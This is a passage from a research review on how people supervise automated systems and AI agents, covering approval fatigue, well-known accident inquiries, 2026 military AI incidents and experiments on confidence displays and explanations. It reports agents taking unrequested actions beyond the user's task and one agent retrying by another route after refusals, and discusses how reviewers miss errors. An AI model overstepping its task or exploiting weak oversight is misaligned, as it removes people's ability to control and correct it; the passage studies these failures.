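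This is good evidence that people approve dangerous commands, but weaker evidence that fatigue is the reason. About 83% of testers approved the command even before they had much chance to tire. Those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was replacing these requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

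An experiment with people who are not programmers also casts doubt on fatigue as the whole explanation. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved each action separately let through 96 of 238 unrequested actions (40%). Another group first set general rules, such as requiring the agent to ask before spending money. Although this group received about 11 requests instead of 18, they were no more careful, and about 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead, mostly with their approval. They may not have recognised that the actions were outside the task, or may have thought them acceptable.

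Other evidence shows that people dislike approval requests, but does not show how their attention changes. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of these requests, but most are probably for safe commands, so even careful users would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may examine plans more carefully, or they may disagree with them more often.

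*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. These reports show how harm can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that repeated approval could reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. One interviewee described refusing several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. These accounts suggest explanations for the measured failures but don't establish which is the most important.

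### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current designs weaken people's ability to supervise agents. Users must pursue their own goals while approving actions, following the agent's plan and judging its results. The agent produces more than they can read, so they take shortcuts. They also do less of the work themselves and gradually lose the skills they need to judge it, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would.

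Mitchell and colleagues describe a risk that goes beyond Bainbridge's argument. Developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, and the next version's errors will be harder to catch. Mitchell and colleagues have not shown that this is happening.

Evidence supports parts of the argument, including overloaded reviewers and misplaced confidence, but there is little direct evidence that reviewing agents' work makes people worse reviewers. In Dissanayake's experiment, people with more experience of agents were neither better nor worse at fixing silent defects, but this is a weak test because it measured 36 people once. A better test would follow reviewers for months and compare those who still do some of the work themselves with those who only review.

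Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people pages to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They accept that better tools would help but doubt they would be enough. The new display did not help people catch more errors, which supports that doubt.

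Another reply is that much light checking is sensible. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe developers as aiming for "efficient, not perfect" oversight, and Dissanayake and colleagues agree that delegating with little checking may be reasonable when a mistake would do limited harm. As with the financial briefs, extra review is worthwhile only when errors are common or serious enough to justify the time.

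This reasoning leaves out the value of practice, which matters if Mitchell and colleagues are right about fading skills. It also assumes that people choose the right work to check. They can often judge the stakes before they see the result by asking who will use it and whether they can undo a mistake. Choosing what to check by how good the finished work looks is much riskier, because the silent defects were in code that looked fine.

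## What do accidents show about operators' judgement?

Accident reports show how professionals judge machines when lives are at stake, which experiments with students cannot do. But investigators have to reconstruct what the operators saw, believed and had time to check, whereas researchers who plant errors in an experiment can count how many people miss them. The reports also mostly cover cases that went badly, and the investigators already know how each one ended.

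### Two hours with an open valve

At Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979. Within ten seconds, pressure rose in the reactor's cooling system, a relief valve opened to release it, and the reactor shut down automatically. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

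President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny, which published its report that October. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light going out meant only that the electric power for opening the valve was off. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure. That level was high and rising even though the reactor was losing water, because steam elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank.

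The operators' training had stressed that they must never let this tank fill up. When emergency pumps started automatically and added about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, an operator shut one down and cut the other's flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. The operators thought they were preventing the system from overfilling, but they were depriving the core of water.

Some of the evidence suggested that the valve was open. Pressure was falling, and the pipe beyond the valve was hotter than 200°F, which one procedure listed as a sign of an open valve. But a leak had kept that pipe near 200°F before the accident, and the shift supervisor attributed the higher reading to heat left over from the valve's brief opening. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

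Time pressure can't explain why the valve stayed open until 6:22, though it may explain the first decisions. The operators could have shut a backup valve at any time but did not suspect that they needed to. One of them testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested shutting it. Unlike the operators, the supervisor had not spent two hours fitting each reading to the first diagnosis.

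### Less than four minutes on the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) adds that intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and that an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, a year earlier.

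Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared the crew's accounts with recordings from Aegis, the ship's system for tracking aircraft and guiding missiles. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. A crew member picked up an identification signal associated with F-14 fighters, probably from another aircraft on the ground there, and the crew began calling the airliner an F-14. Someone looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it, perhaps because it had left 27 minutes late. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings. Crew members then reported it was descending towards the ship, but the recordings show it was climbing.

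Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the gun battle. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so somebody had to read it on a smaller display and compare successive figures to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers relied on what the crew told him, and Fogarty thought the decision reasonable on that information. Fogarty suggested that some of the crew, under stress, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

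Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. Fogarty's report supports only the narrower claim that Aegis tracked the climb correctly and received a kind of transponder code that airliners use but military aircraft can also use. So the crew misread or misreported data from which they could have identified the aircraft correctly, rather than overruling a correct identification by Aegis.

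### Patriot and Aegis

Like Aegis, the Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can run in modes that range from manual identification to automatic firing, where a person can only stop the launch. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. In another incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

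A Patriot battery shot down an RAF Tornado on 23 March, killing its two crew. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot software had classified the aircraft as a missile of the kind that homes in on radars. The battery's crew checked for a friendly identification signal and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. Their own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of who was flying where. They believed a missile was coming at them, had about a minute to decide, and fired. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the battery's crew had waited, because the aircraft's course was changing.

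Ten days later, a Patriot battery killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), a commander responded to a false missile track by ordering the launchers to be ready, without meaning to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as the launchers were ready. On this account, the commander misjudged both the threat and the state of the system.

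Kahn and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two services to doctrine and training. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave so little time to respond. Critics said Patriot training consisted of rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Success in the 1991 Gulf War had also given crews reason to trust the system. In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and an operator approved firing on a misidentified aircraft. Requiring approval for each launch did not protect the aircraft, because the crews had learned to approve quickly.

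On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so manually even when the system is in an automatic mode. A Navy manual warns them that the identification equipment may be faulty, but it dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it is weak evidence of what that crew had learned. The manual also tells sailors who are short of time and get no correct reply to assume that the contact is an enemy, so distrust of a machine can make people more willing to fire.

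The comparison shows that organisations can use similar automation very differently, but not which approach is safer. The Vincennes alone killed far more people than the Patriot batteries did in 2003, but neither death toll is meaningful without the number of opportunities for error. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that up to 60 Patriot units had operated among 41,000 coalition flights, so even a tiny chance of error per encounter could produce a few tragedies. Kahn and colleagues report that the board blamed a series of human and machine failures, and criticised Patriot's displays, software and operating philosophy.

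### Six seconds in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat, was supposed to take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report combines the car's data with video of Vasquez.

| Seconds before the crash | The car | Vasquez |
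|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is likely and starts a one-second delay | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to slow | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Takes the wheel |

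The software did not allow for pedestrians crossing the road away from a crosswalk, and it discarded the record of Herzberg's movement whenever it reclassified her. Uber had added the one-second delay so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while the test software was driving. With both changes, Uber was counting on the operator to act, but the car gave Vasquez no warning until the delay was over.

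A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs about four seconds to stop from 44 mph. Vasquez looked up about one second before the collision, too late for any judgement about the pedestrian or the software to help. The important judgement was Vasquez's earlier one that the car could manage without being watched. Vasquez had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

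The safety board concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her personal phone. It added that Uber had assessed the risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about their complacency. Police believed she had been watching a television programme. Her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and had been looking at work messages on another device.

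### Petrov and the successes that nobody records

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to assess the warning. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) presents Petrov as the person people imagine when they ask for a human to control nuclear weapons, and says he chose not to alert his superiors. In Petrov's own later accounts, he did call them, but told them the alarm was false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably caused the false alarm.

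Petrov had minutes to decide and no way to be sure. He later explained that a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles, that the system was new and he did not fully trust it, and that radar operators had seen nothing. Each of these was a sound reason to judge an attack less likely. He also did not need to be certain, because reporting a false attack as real could have been catastrophic, while a few minutes' delay in reporting a real one might have changed less. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that users of automated early-warning systems could surrender their judgement to them in a crisis. Petrov kept his own judgement, but the evidence for how he reasoned comes mostly from interviews years afterwards, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

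The world learned about Petrov only in the 1990s. Most successful interventions are less dramatic and leave no public record. An operator who rejects a bad proposal may carry on with the shift. Accident reports therefore can't show how often operators correct a machine's mistakes, or whether they do so more often than they make things worse.

The same selection makes it hard to learn what causes accidents. Suppose operators had dismissed an alarm before 80 of 100 accidents. If they also dismiss an alarm on 80% of uneventful shifts, dismissing an alarm doesn't help predict which shifts will end in an accident. To find out whether they do, investigators would have to study ordinary work as well. Some airlines do this by putting observers in the cockpit on routine flights, where they see crews make and correct errors that would otherwise go unreported.

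The Kemeny commission found a close precedent for the Three Mile Island accident. In September 1977 the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there made the same misjudgement, cutting the flow of emergency water because the pressuriser level was rising. But the reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and they discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes. The core was undamaged, and the incident attracted far less attention than Three Mile Island later did. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

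### Two military cases from 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children, though other counts differ slightly. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed a football pitch and playground markings at the site.

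Unnamed US officials have told several news organisations that American forces carried out the strike, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime. The Pentagon's investigators had not published their findings by 26 November. In July, CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said military leaders had not ordered the usual review of the intelligence.

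Claims about the operators' judgement come largely from anonymous officials. Those who spoke to Bloomberg, whose investigation Torpey summarises, said that outdated records still listed the school as a military site. Staff entered the site into Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, which recommended it as a target for the first day. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Some users apparently expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why.

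If that is right, they made an unusual kind of omission error. A system that doesn't check for old records gives no warning whether the records are good or bad, so the operator can't infer anything from the lack of a warning. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function that checks the intelligence for inconsistencies.

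Others blame people. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reported this view in March, citing former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the retired general Jack Shanahan, who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. In EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus says only that he believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have relied too much on Maven's recommendation.

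The public does not know what the person who approved the strike saw, or for how long. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, but this average doesn't show how much time anyone had to check the school, because many teams work at once and prepare targets in advance. Bloomberg's sources said that the pace reduced the time for further confirmation. They also said that the team responsible for preventing civilian harm at US Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, and that no such team reviewed the site before the launch.

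The other case ended without harm. In September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that a report circulated that spring had described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary. CNN's four anonymous sources said that an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, and that the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report. Aircraft were already in the air when officials checked the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

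The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. Keating thinks the incident looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That may be right, but nobody has said publicly whether the analyst checked the answer, had contrary evidence or had time to look for any. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their data came from, and that AI makes it easier to be confident without knowing. The report's standard format may also have made its readers more confident, because it made a chatbot's guess look like ordinary intelligence work.

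The ship case is also a rare public example of people catching a machine's error in time. It became public because the operation went so far that, according to one source, it "almost started a war". If the analyst had noticed the mistake at once, it would probably never have been reported. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks afterwards whether the answer was right. Without such checks, a military can't tell whether its tools are improving its decisions.

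### Knowing how it ended

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published experiments on how knowing an outcome changes people's estimates of how likely it was. Participants read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Some read an account that left out the ending. Others read that one of the four outcomes had happened, and that outcome differed between groups.

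| Outcome | Average estimate without an ending | Average estimate after reading that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each group found the ending it was given more predictable. Learning what happened can be a good reason to think it was likely all along, but these endings contradicted each other, so the groups can't all have been learning something true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the story mattered. In a further experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still couldn't ignore it.

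Hindsight bias affects how people read an inquiry. The hot pipe at Three Mile Island now stands out as the decisive clue, but at the time it was one reading among many, and the operators had an ordinary explanation for it. The bias can also make judgement look better, since Petrov's reasoning would look much worse if the missiles had been real. The size of the effect varies, and a 1991 analysis by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham, which combined 122 studies, found that it was small on average. Hindsight bias is therefore a reason to examine verdicts of carelessness closely, but not to dismiss them all.

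### Whether "operator error" explains anything

The engineer David Woods and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker argue that investigators should begin with an operator's error, not end with it. People generally do what makes sense to them given their knowledge, attention and goals. Saying that the operators at Three Mile Island "failed to recognise" an open valve only describes what happened. Investigators also have to explain why operators who wanted to keep the reactor safe saw no need to close it.

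The Kemeny commission called inappropriate operator action the major factor that turned the incident at Three Mile Island into a serious accident. It traced that action to poor training, unclear procedures, control-room design and the failure to learn from earlier incidents. A different crew had made the same mistake at Davis-Besse, which strongly supports this explanation. Replacing the individual operators would therefore be unlikely to prevent the mistake from happening again.

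Almost anything a person does makes sense to them in some way, including driving home drunk, so investigators who stop at the operator's reasons can't tell a mistake from a risk taken knowingly. The psychologist James Reason proposed asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If so, blame is probably misplaced. There is also evidence that responsibility affects how carefully people check. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

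The Vasquez case is difficult for both sides, though Woods and Dekker's approach explains much of it. The car usually drove itself without trouble, so Vasquez had little reason to expect this trip to be different. Uber had removed the second operator from its cars some months earlier. It filmed its operators but rarely reviewed the recordings, so a habit of looking away could develop without anyone correcting it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had limited control.

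Even so, the operators at Three Mile Island were watching their instruments and misread them, whereas Vasquez was not watching the road. Uber prohibited phone use while driving, and unless the lawyers' account of the work messages is correct, no misleading display made looking down seem like part of the task. The safety board thought an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 not to charge Uber.

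Reason's question would help here, but we can't answer it from the public evidence. If most of Uber's operators regularly looked at their phones, the company had created a job that people could not do properly. If hardly any did, Vasquez's conduct explains much more of the crash. Uber's recordings could have shown how common the behaviour was.

Vasquez seems to bear some responsibility, because the danger was obvious and putting the phone away was easy. But that judgement is about fairness and does little to show how to prevent similar crashes. When Volvo simulated the crash with its emergency braking switched on, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 versions. The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause but addressed its recommendations to Uber, Arizona, the federal road-safety regulator and the association of state vehicle authorities.

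## Do displays of confidence and explanations improve supervision?

A misleading light contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island, and the large screens on the Vincennes left out altitude. Better displays are an obvious remedy for such mistakes, and designers have tried showing operators a machine's confidence, its reasoning and explanations of its advice. These additions readily change how often people accept the advice, but they are less effective at helping people tell right advice from wrong.

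### Describing a situation or commanding an action

A status display shows the operator what is happening, such as ice forming on an aircraft's tail, while a command display shows what to do about it. Command displays save time, but a pilot who has to work out the response from a status display may notice that the diagnosis doesn't match how the controls feel.

Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared status and command displays in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001). Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tail in eight and nowhere in four. Mistaking one kind of ice for the other is dangerous because pilots recover from a stalled wing by lowering the nose and from a stalled tail by raising it. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status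 display and nine had a command display. The displays were right 70% of the time.

*Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports stall rates without separating the two displays. Pilots stalled 30% of the time with no aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with wrong information. At those rates, pilots using an aid that is right 70% of the time would stall in about 39% of encounters, more often than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the stall rate without it.

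Wrong information did the most harm with command displays and unfamiliar icing, so Sarter and Schroeder preferred status displays for any aid that can err. But pilots also did worse with a wrong status display than with no aid, so having to choose the response themselves did not reliably make them question the diagnosis. Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, still see a case for command displays in emergencies such as a stall, when hesitating may be worse than sometimes doing the wrong thing.

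Other experiments found a smaller difference or none. In the life-support simulation, Manzey and colleagues found as much automation bias with an aid that only diagnosed faults as with one that also recommended a response, though with groups of 14, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The system recommended a vehicle in half the missions, and 82.5% of its recommendations were right. Students chose correctly 89% of the time with recommendations and 85% without. Recommendations made them slightly worse at noticing errors in the system's supporting information (93% of judgements correct, compared with 94% without). These students had up to a minute and all the data on screen, whereas the pilots had to act quickly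 on ambiguous sensations.

### Confidence displays and graded alarms

Operators can't tell from an aid's overall reliability whether to believe its current advice. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in that advice would help. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an icing aid. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the others saw the confidence display. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, rather than fixate on it.

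Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, point out a drawback in this result. Many pilots reported that they rejected low-confidence advice, so they rejected it even when it was right.

Graded alarms apply the same idea to warnings. The server alarm described earlier sounded for 95 faulty changes and 995 safe ones. Suppose it now shows red when the evidence passes a stricter threshold and amber when it passes only the old one. Red would cover 76 faulty changes and about 100 safe ones, and amber would cover 19 faulty changes and about 895 safe ones. Suppose also that a miss does 20 times as much harm as a needless stop. With only one kind of alarm, an operator with no other evidence would have to stop every flagged change. With graded alarms, the operator should stop the red changes and let the amber ones through. That avoids about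 895 needless stops but allows 19 misses, which do as much harm as 380 needless stops.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which graded alarms helped, and others by Bartlett and McCarley in which graded certainty did not. Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment suggests why results differ. They asked 131 students to choose vehicles for 200 missions using an aid that was right 75% of the time. For about half the students, the aid marked its advice "highly confident" (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat confident" (right 60% of the time).

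The students accepted 91% of right advice labelled "highly confident" and 87% of right advice labelled "somewhat confident", but they rejected only 64% of wrong advice labelled "highly confident", compared with 74% labelled "somewhat confident". Overall, they were no better at telling right advice from wrong than students who saw no labels. In signal detection terms, the labels changed the students' criterion, or how readily they accepted advice, but not their sensitivity.

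Students had little to gain from the aid in this task. They were right about 83% of the time in practice missions without it. By following all highly confident advice and otherwise relying on themselves, they could have expected to reach about 86.5%, and they actually reached about 85%. A confidence display helps most when the operator does well on the cases that the machine finds hard. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed confident advice more readily but did not make better decisions, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

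Operators also need to know their own limits to use a machine's confidence. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that showing an AI system's confidence made people accept wrong advice less often but reject correct advice more often. People who misjudged their own ability relied on the AI wrongly more often, whether or not its confidence was accurate.

### When the stated confidence is wrong

A confidence display can mislead if the machine is overconfident. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs with help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The confidence it displayed averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The 80% group accepted 41% of the AI's wrong advice, and its advice raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points. In the 70% group, the figures were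 28% and 11.9 points. Only 26% of the 80% group noticed that the AI was overconfident.

In a second experiment, the researchers told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback. About three quarters now recognised the problem, and those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often. But they also came to distrust its predictions and rejected good advice more often, so their overall results did not improve.

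People can learn to correct for misleading confidence if they get enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI system had correctly said which colour of moving dots was more numerous. The numbers were secretly equal, so people could rely only on the AI's stated confidence. They learned the answer each time, and the AI was right half the time.

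| The AI's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Neither too high nor too low | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation:

log odds that the AI is right, as the person sees it = b + w × log odds of its stated confidence

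The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50%. The first term, b, is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each answer, people adjust both in proportion to how surprised they were. On average they began with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69, so they took a stated 50% to mean about 65%. Correcting for an overconfident AI mainly requires a lower b. Correcting for reversed confidence requires a negative w, which 44% of the people in that group never reached. Their average w ended near zero, which means they had learned to ignore the confidence figure but not to treat high confidence as a sign that the AI was likely to be wrong.

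Few operators can learn from confidence figures as informative as those in this experiment, which separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer would have judged 97% of the answers correctly.

Chatbots often express doubt in words instead of numbers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) cites research in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to verify an answer. However, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* describes hedging that lowered acceptance without raising accuracy. Hedging doesn't help people choose which answers to check if the same phrase appears on every answer.

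### Showing goals, reasoning and expected results

Designers use "transparency" for displays that make a machine's workings understandable. A common scheme by Chen and colleagues has three levels: the machine's goals, the reasoning behind its advice, and the results it expects if the operator follows the advice. Suppose the power-grid assistant from earlier proposes its usual switching without accounting for the line that is out for maintenance. The first level shows its goal, which is to relieve an overloaded line. The second lists the lines it took into account, so the operator could notice that one of them is out of service. The third shows a comfortable load on the parallel line, which is falsely reassuring because the forecast is based on the same mistake.

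Reviews of the research are mostly favourable. Gegoff and colleagues and Tatasciore and colleagues cite several reviews which found that operators used automation more accurately when it was more transparent, usually without slower decisions or a heavier workload. A systematic review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues also reported promising effects on situation awareness.

Displays can produce these average gains while barely helping people reject wrong advice, which supervisors need to do. In the 200-mission experiment, more transparency helped students tell right advice from wrong, sped up their correct decisions by about a second and slightly reduced their workload. But almost all the benefit came from accepting good advice. Among students without confidence labels, acceptance of right advice rose from 85% to 91%, while rejection of wrong advice rose only from 72% to 73%, even though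 the display made the aid's errors visible, for example by leaving out the symbol for a condition that the aid had overlooked. Some other experiments found that transparency made people reject wrong advice less often.

Extra information also slowed people down in the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, where correct decisions took 17.8 seconds with it and 14.2 seconds without it. But people decided faster with a fuller display than with a sparser one (15.7 seconds compared with 19.9), probably because the fuller display's symbols showed how the system had reached each score. The extra information improved students' choices only when it came with a recommendation, though the statistical evidence for that difference was weak.

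*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an air traffic control experiment in which transparency helped more with failures. Fitri Trapsilawati and colleagues gave 48 people with air traffic control experience an aid that advised them how to keep aircraft apart. All of them had the flat map, seen from above, that controllers normally use, and half also had a side view showing the aircraft's heights. After several periods of faultless advice, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft too close to a third. Those with the side view coped much better with this first failure, and they could answer more questions about the traffic, such as a particular flight's relative altitude.

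Only the side view clearly helped people deal with bad advice. This may be because it showed the traffic itself, whereas the students' display mostly showed the aid's calculations, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks and participants.

### Explanations of individual recommendations

An explanation gives reasons for one piece of advice, in the hope that a person will spot a bad reason. Early results were disappointing. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations encouraged people to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong, and made them no more accurate than confidence figures alone did. Some explanations mark the areas of a chest X-ray that a model used, but this doesn't show whether the model's conclusion was right. In Jabbour's 2023 study of clinicians facing a biased model, Bihorac notes, these markings did little to restore the accuracy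 the clinicians had lost.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are more varied. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, a 2025 study of 76 doctors, tested explanations modelled on how dermatologists reason. The doctors' balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to catching melanomas and recognising harmless growths, rose from 79.9% with the AI's answer alone to 82.7% with explanations. The gain was small, and while 34 doctors improved, 20 got worse.

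The effect of an explanation can depend heavily on the reader's expertise. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, summarises a 2026 study by Orson Xu and colleagues of nearly 800 people diagnosing skin conditions. A language model's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Experienced primary care physicians resisted bad advice, while medical students deferred more to the AI. The physicians' resistance weakened if they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

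Whether explanations help also depends on the task. In the first experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people tried to find the missing piece of a visual pattern. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw an explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy stayed about the same, at 48.8%. In a second experiment with visual puzzles, explanations again brought no significant gain over the answer alone.

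The result was very different with verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. Four groups of 20 people each answered ten questions, and the AI was right on 60% of them.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
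| Answer and an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who were given the AI's explanations did better than the AI alone, which is rare in this research. They still left more than half of its errors uncorrected.

Explaining why a system is uncertain may help less than displaying its confidence. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), roughly 200 people saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or neither. The groups did not differ in how confident they felt or how much they said they relied on the AI.

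### Do explanations help only when they make checking cheaper?

Some researchers propose that an explanation helps only if it makes checking the answer easier than doing the task. A route drawn through a maze does this, because following the line takes much less effort than finding the way out. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes and found that explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers when the maze was hard but the explanation was easy to follow.

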